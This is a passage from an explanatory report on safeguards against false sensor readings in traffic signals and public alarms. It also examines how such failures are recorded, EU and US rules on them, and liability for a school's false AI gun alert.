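Suppose 10 cars a minute leave intersection A for intersection B, but the sensor at B counts 40 arrivals a minute. Unless about 30 cars joined from side streets or car parks, one of the counts is wrong. If A's count is correct, averaging the two gives 25, which is still far too high for B and makes the figure for A wrong as well. Identifying the wrong count and discarding it would work better, but this requires a third measurement.

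This comparison can reveal a stuck detector as well as a false queue. It works less well if many cars enter between the intersections or the attacker falsifies both counts. It is also delayed by the time cars take to travel from A to B, which is 40 seconds if the intersections are 500 metres apart and cars travel at 12.5 metres a second.

*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) applies the idea to individual cars. As a car drives from one roadside unit to the next, its reported distance from the first should grow and its distance to the second should shrink. The system treats a vehicle that fails this test as malicious. It could therefore flag an honest driver who turns round, and it would accept invented positions that form a smooth journey between the units.

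### Training on bad data and repairing it

Training can also prepare a learned controller for bad readings. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes early work by Rodrigues and Azevedo, who simulated sensor failures at a single intersection in 2019. They randomly dropped information during training and used historical traffic patterns to make the controller less dependent on complete data.

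Such training probably helps most against errors that resemble those in the training data. It does not always help, as the mixed results in *Sim2Signal* showed. Similarly, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found that a controller trained on one pattern of journeys handled similar patterns well but did worse on very different ones.

MDRC, from Li and colleagues, repairs the controller's data and leaves the controller itself unchanged. To estimate missing readings, it uses data from the detectors that still work, the preceding readings and the previous signal phase. The researchers tested it with three adaptive controllers on five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. The table shows in how many of these 15 combinations the adaptive controller still gave shorter journeys than fixed-time control.

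| Missing data | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| One of four directions | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Two of four directions | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Repair with MDRC takes about 28 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a traffic light. Knowing when to use it is harder. MDRC relies on other software to flag bad data, and the test skipped that step by applying MDRC to all the corrupted readings. In practice, MDRC would leave missed faults unrepaired and replace wrongly flagged good readings with estimates.

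Repairing sensor data can also do harm. In one Jinan test with strong noise, it increased average travel time under max-pressure control from 307 to 321 seconds. It also fills gaps with typical traffic patterns, so it would probably underestimate a queue caused by a crash on a road whose detectors had failed.

### Limits and fallback

Limits on green times and rules that prevent conflicting lights from turning green together work regardless of what caused a bad sensor reading. Adaptive control can still be beneficial within these constraints. The learned controller in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* followed the standard American phase structure and still outperformed actuated control. In Li and colleagues' nine-hour test with roadside equipment, the system never recommended a phase outside the permitted plan.

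A maximum green time limits the harm from a false queue reading but doesn't prevent it. If a false reading keeps a light green for its 45-second maximum when 15 seconds would be enough, the cross street waits an extra 30 seconds in every cycle. Lowering the maximum to 30 seconds halves the extra wait, but it also cuts the green short when the long queue is real, such as after a football match.

Switching to fixed-time control removes live data from the decision. It clearly helps when much of that data is missing, as in the Jinan and Hangzhou tests without data from two directions.

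Falling back to the timetable is much harder to justify when spoofing is suspected. In Cologne, drivers waited longer under the timetable than under the worst realistic attack on the learned controller. An attacker could therefore do more harm by sending data so obviously false that the system switched to the timetable. A better timetable would reduce this problem. If only one detector has failed, the recall setting, which serves that detector's lane in every cycle, is a smaller step than fallback and usually a better one.

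### Look, restrict, evacuate

Gas and flood alarms have no timetable to fall back on, but staff can escalate their response as the evidence grows, first looking, then restricting access, then evacuating. The cost rule for imprecise alarms sets a separate threshold for each step. Suppose missing a real gas leak does 10,000 units of harm, and an unnecessary response does the harm shown here.

| Step | Harm if unnecessary | Act if the chance of a leak is above |
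|---|---|---|
| Check other sensors or send someone to look | 1 | 0.01% |
| Close the street | 100 | 1% |
| Evacuate the buildings | 1,000 | 9% |

If one gas alarm in 200 is real, the first alarm justifies only an inspection. Suppose a second sensor nearby also detects gas, and such a detection is 10 times as likely in a real leak as in a false alarm. The odds of a real leak rise from 1:199 to 10:199, a chance of about 5%, which is enough to close the street. If a firefighter's handheld meter adds equally strong evidence, the chance rises to about 33%, and the buildings should be evacuated. These calculations assume that the readings are independent. If the sensors share a fault, as the Nevada seismic stations did, the second reading adds much less evidence.

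How long staff can spend on checks depends on the deadline:

time for checking = time until harm − time needed to evacuate

If a flood will arrive in three hours and evacuation takes one, staff have two hours to check the warning. If it will arrive in 40 minutes, they have no time to check and should start the evacuation at once. The staff who mistakenly set off Washington's tsunami sirens had time to check.

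The order can also change, as it did when Network Rail stopped trains in Lancaster before inspecting the bridge.

Published tests of staged responses seem to be rare. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a similar design for cars. A check that takes less than 10 milliseconds compares a reported position with lidar and radar data, and the system escalates the case if neither sensor detects a vehicle there. When weather or buildings block the sensors, it escalates every message that contains a position. This is cautious, but if people in a city control room had to review these cases, many would arrive at once in bad weather, when staff are already busy.

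### The price of caution

Every extra check can reject a true alarm. If an alarm must pass five independent checks that each keep 98% of true alarms, only about 90% of true alarms get through. Checks also take time, and whether the delay matters depends on how fast the harm develops. Shen and colleagues' detector needs about 15 seconds of computing on a cheap device, plus 6 seconds to collect camera images. That is acceptable at a traffic light, because the attack on I-SIG took far longer to cause a jam.

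The same delay would make many earthquake warnings useless, and a driver can't wait long either. If cars send one message a second and a braking warning requires three consistent messages, the check takes at least two seconds, during which a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres.

When a warning must go out within seconds, it is usually better to run only very fast checks first and continue checking afterwards, so that a false alarm can be cancelled quickly. The first action should then be one that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as telling people to take cover.

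### Which safeguard for which error?

Simulations support the entries for camera comparison against spoofing and for repair of missing data. Most of the other entries follow from how the safeguards work and still need testing, especially against an attacker who knows about them.

| Safeguard | Sensor fault | Missing data | Ambiguous scene | Model error | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | No | No | No | No | Stops outsiders, not dishonest or deceived senders |
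| Plausibility check | Catches impossible readings | Catches some sudden gaps | Helps if later images differ | Catches impossible reports | Catches crude attacks |
| Comparison with an independent sensor | Yes, unless both share the fault | Yes, where the second sensor has coverage | Yes, if the second sensor has a clear view | Yes, if it does not rely on the same image | Yes, unless the attacker deceives both |
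| Comparison between intersections | Catches large count errors | Can reveal uncounted cars | Catches large miscounts | Catches large miscounts | Catches inconsistent counts |
| Training on bad data, or repair | Helps with familiar faults | Often helps, less so in large outages | Little evidence | Little evidence | Helps with familiar attacks |
| Limits on the controller | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm |
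| Fallback to fixed-time control | Yes, once somebody notices | Yes, especially in large outages | Yes, once somebody notices | Yes, once somebody notices | Yes, but an attacker may trigger it |
| Staged response | Yes, if there is time to check | No, if no alarm starts it | Yes, if a closer look is possible | Yes, if staff use other evidence | Yes, unless the attacker also falsifies the later evidence |

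## How are these failures recorded, and who is answerable?

Nobody keeps a full count of the false readings that have led to wrong decisions on roads, in schools or in public warnings. The record consists of operators' statements, official investigations, lawsuits, news stories and databases, compiled for different purposes and with different ideas of what counts as a failure. The law is also unfinished. The EU's main duties for AI in traffic control and emergency dispatch will not apply until December 2027, and the students handcuffed at Kenwood High School are suing mostly under laws much older than gun-detection software.

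### What each kind of record can establish

| Record | Good evidence of | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own account | Times and technical causes | Its own mistakes, and events outside its system |
| Inspector general's report | Procedures, training and missing paperwork | How often the same thing happens elsewhere |
| Regulator's audit | Error rates over a set period | Events between audits |
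| Court filing | What each side claims | What is true, until a court rules |
| Press report | What people saw and suffered | Failures that hurt nobody |
| Incident database | Where to find reports of an event | How common such events are |

Most of these records come from Kenwood, and they differ. The school system's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. Later that week, she said administrators are expected to deal directly with central security staff, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The superintendent said that police respond only after someone verifies a credible threat, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. That procedure was not followed at Kenwood.

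The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and community update* (2025) is more careful, stating that after the cancellation "No further action was taken in the Omnilert system." This is accurate, but the false alarm reached the police by phone, and the system's log would not include that call.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated further because people had complained that the software was ineffective and targeted students of colour. Omnilert, the vendor, had blamed the alert on the lighting, the colouring of the crisp bag and the way Taki Allen held it. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of his hand, according to The Baltimore Banner. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right, because Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from releasing the image. Its spokesperson said the object still looks like a gun to most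 people, but Allen, who saw the picture when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips.

Press reports can change the figures they repeat. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as a finding that 99% of alerts had been false positives, a slight overstatement that the plaintiffs also make.

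An audit is the only one of these records likely to count missed events, as the tests on English motorways did. Investigators who start from a false alarm have no reason to look for events that raised no alarm.

### Two events, and a count of zero, one or two

The AI Incident Database lists ShakeAlert as the "alleged implicated AI system" behind the false earthquake alert of December 2025. The entry contains no evidence that ShakeAlert uses machine learning. It draws on two press reports, and the Reuters excerpt calls the system "automatic", a much broader term. The rule that failed that morning, which requires a minimum number of stations, is an ordinary one that engineers could write by hand. The published explanation of the error does not rely on machine learning, though other parts of ShakeAlert may use it.

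A program assigned some of the entry's labels from MIT's classification of AI risks. These labels list AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The US Geological Survey's explanation begins with bad data from the stations, caused mostly by a communications fault. Because the event is labeled as an AI failure, a reader searching the database for failed data links might miss it.

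The false picture of the bridge in Lancaster raises the opposite problem, because the reading was certainly false but the role of AI is uncertain. The OECD's monitor, which collects and labels news articles, lists 11 about Lancaster and labels ten of them as describing an AI incident. The exception is the BBC's article, which it labels "Complementary Information" on the grounds that the only AI system involved was the chatbot that helped to analyse the picture. It labels Yahoo's article, which has the same headline, as describing an incident on the grounds that AI made the picture and therefore caused the disruption.

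Both labels follow from their assumptions, but the second assumption is unproven. Two weeks after the event, the law firm CMS wrote that the picture's origin was unverified and that no formal investigation had begun (*When a fake photo stops the trains*, 2025).

A database that required proof of AI would include neither event. One that accepted suspected AI but excluded ordinary automation would include only Lancaster, and one that also accepted ordinary automation would include both. If a database counted articles instead of events, Lancaster alone would count as ten incidents. Each of these rules can suit some purposes, but the total could rise simply because the editors changed the rule or more newspapers covered the same story.

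### Why there is no overall rate

A failure reaches a database only after several things have happened:

recorded failures = real failures × share noticed × share reported × share the database accepts

Suppose one city has 1,000 failures in a year, notices 10% of them, and the press reports 10% of those. Another city has 100 failures, notices 50% of them, and the press reports 20% of those. If a database accepts every press report, it will record 10 failures for each city, even though the first had ten times as many.

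Baltimore County had thousands of alerts, most of them probably false positives, but only a few became public, including the one at Kenwood. Near misses of this kind would be the best evidence of what reviewers catch, but the records stay in the files of schools and vendors.

The AI Incident Database normally requires a report from outside the database, and it can list a similar event as a "variant" of an earlier one when the cause, the harm and the system are the same. Grouping events this way avoids clutter, but a fault repeated 50 times may appear as a single incident.

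Records of attacks are probably the least complete, because a city may log forged detector readings as a sensor fault. The recorded number of attacks on traffic signals could be low because attacks are rare or because nobody recognised them.

A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of images a camera system examined or the number of timing decisions a controller made. Vendors and operators rarely publish these counts. Without them, even a complete list of failures could not show whether a system fails once in a thousand decisions or once in a billion. Even with them, combining the figures for traffic signals, gun detectors and earthquake alerts would make little sense, because a signal makes a decision every few seconds and ShakeAlert has issued fewer than 200 alerts since 2019.

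### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes in this category AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, and AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities for dispatching them.

The European Commission has published draft examples for road traffic, and European Commission's *Essential Services* covers emergency response.

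| System | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |
| AI that analyses traffic but triggers no changes | No | It only provides insights |
| AI that ranks emergency calls by urgency | Yes | It evaluates and classifies calls |
| AI that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | No | It does not classify the call |
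| AI that dispatches wildfire crews or recommends where to send them | Yes | It has a decisive role in dispatch |
| AI that monitors seismic activity for signs of disaster | No | It has no link to dispatch |

The exemption for transcription is hard to defend, because if the software writes down the wrong address, an ambulance may go to the wrong street even when a person judges how urgent the call is. The last row also implies that an earthquake detector would not count as high-risk under the emergency-services rule, even if it used AI and warned millions of people. Annex III does not mention gun detection. A gun detector that calls the police by itself might count as a dispatch system, but one that only sends a picture to school staff probably would not.

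A company cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A chain of agents that reported steam as a fire and then diverted an ambulance would count as one system. This is sensible because each agent's step could look harmless by itself.

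The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law from July, may offer another way out because it narrows what counts as a safety component. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". The learned signal controllers in Cologne were trained with rewards for shorter waits and queues, so a vendor could argue that such a product only optimises traffic. The Commission's draft guidelines from May support the opposite reading, and the final version will have to resolve the conflict.

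For systems that do count, Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resilience to errors, faults and attempts to manipulate the system, but sets no maximum error rate. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a city that buys a signal controller should at least receive a figure. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to the authorities. An hour-long jam that clears by itself or a false positive that a reviewer cancels would probably not qualify.

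None of these duties applies yet to the systems in Annex III. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that it moved the duties' starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. That is a fair reason, but the delay leaves cities that buy AI signal controllers before then without the accuracy statements the Act will require.

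Even after 2027, people affected by traffic systems will have fewer rights than people affected by emergency dispatch. *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) points out that the Act's right to an explanation does not cover critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Public bodies also do not have to assess how such a system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Lawmakers expected other EU laws to provide equivalent protection, but Butt and colleagues find that those laws protect the reliability of the infrastructure and give residents no right to an explanation.

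The more difficult cases involve several operators. In December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked main roads that emergency vehicles needed. The utility, the city and Waymo could each explain its own system without explaining the blockage. After an event like this, somebody needs the power to collect records from all the operators, although a right to an explanation for every long red light would be of little use.

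A person who is harmed could sue under the EU's revised product liability law, which covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose technical documents. The claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which becomes difficult when three systems contributed. In February 2025, the EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have eased this burden for AI.

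### The rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Annex III. Federal guidance is voluntary, including the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the framework for critical infrastructure that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024. The Homeland Security framework suggests how developers and infrastructure operators should divide their responsibilities. Neither framework sets how many false vehicles a traffic signal must withstand. In January 2026, as Butt and colleagues note, NIST asked for information about the security of AI agents, which is an early step towards guidance.

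In Maryland, the inspector general's recommendations after Kenwood do not set a permitted rate of false or missed alerts. The reported claims in the Kenwood lawsuit rest on general law, such as the limits on police searches, not on a state standard for school gun detection.

### Dividing the blame for Kenwood

The students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court, accusing the defendants of unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. Their lawyer also mentions product liability, according to WSVN. The students want damages and a pause in the use of Omnilert. By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations.

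| Party | What it controlled | What the students' side says | Its answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | The detector, the first human check and the form of the alert | The technology is prone to false alerts | The alert went to human review, and every recipient was told of the cancellation |
| School system and principal | Who received alerts, staff training and the call to the school's officer | The principal passed on a cancelled alert | No comment on the suit; it said earlier that she did not know of the cancellation |
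| Police | How officers approached the students | Officers had the picture but did not review it first | No comment on the suit; they said in 2025 that officers responded appropriately to the information they had |

Each party can point to a mistake by another. Omnilert told CBS News that its involvement ended once the alert was marked as resolved and that the system "operated as designed". That is probably true if the system is designed to flag anything that might be a gun. But according to The New Republic, the company has also claimed that its software "distinguishes guns from inert objects" such as phones and tools. A school that relied on this claim might reasonably have expected fewer false alerts and prepared its staff less carefully.

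The school system itself had set up Omnilert to notify administrators and police once the vendor's staff approved an alert, according to the complaint as IBTimes UK describes it. The police therefore received the alert before the school system had finished reviewing it. The students are also suing the safety director who correctly cancelled the alert, presumably because his department was responsible for the procedures.

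American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that displaying "cancelled" across the picture in every cancelled alert costs $20,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a needless armed search by 5 percentage points. If such a search does $2 million of harm, the expected benefit is $100,000 a year, so leaving the change out would be careless. The rule helps divide responsibility because different parties could have taken different precautions. Omnilert could have changed the picture, the school system could have shortened the list of recipients, and the police could have required officers to look at the image before they arrived.

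The strongest claim against the police concerns how officers chose to approach four teenagers after receiving a report of a gun. The same question would arise if a caller, rather than software, had made the false report. A court could also find that the officers acted reasonably given what they knew and still hold the school system responsible for what it told them.

In Lancaster, whoever made the picture would be the obvious person to answer for the delays, but nobody has identified them. CMS asks who should pay when misinformation leads to inspections and passenger refunds, but does not answer the question.

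### Should vendors have to publish their error rates?

The main argument for publishing figures is that buyers cannot compare products without them. Baltimore County agreed to pay $2.6 million over three years for Omnilert, but the public learned how rarely its alerts required police only after complaints led to an investigation. Published figures would also let researchers check marketing claims and schools see whether their own systems were performing unusually badly.

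One objection is that the same performance can be expressed as very different error rates. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If that is right, and the software searches 9,500 cameras, as the inspector general reported, the average camera produces one false positive about every 26 months. If each camera supplied one image a minute, the software would wrongly flag fewer than one image in a million. A vendor would probably publish the last figure and a critic the first, and both figures would be accurate.

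Requiring vendors to publish a rate can also encourage bad behaviour. A vendor that had to publish only its precision could raise it by missing more guns, which is the reverse of the problem with New York's ShotSpotter score. The same software would also score worse in schools with few guns than in schools with many.

These are good objections to publishing a single rate, but much weaker ones to publishing the counts behind it. A useful yearly report would give the number of cameras, hours of operation and alerts, and how many of those alerts were cancelled by reviewers, reached the police or involved a real gun. It would also list known misses and the results of tests with staged weapons, because ordinary use reveals few misses. Small schools might need to combine their figures, since one real gun could completely change a single school's results.

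Vendors might also argue that publication would help attackers. Operators can reasonably keep the locations of blind spots, alarm thresholds and the details of successful spoofing tests confidential for that reason. But the argument does not justify withholding yearly totals, because knowing that 9,500 cameras produced about 4,400 false positives in a year would not tell anyone which camera to avoid.
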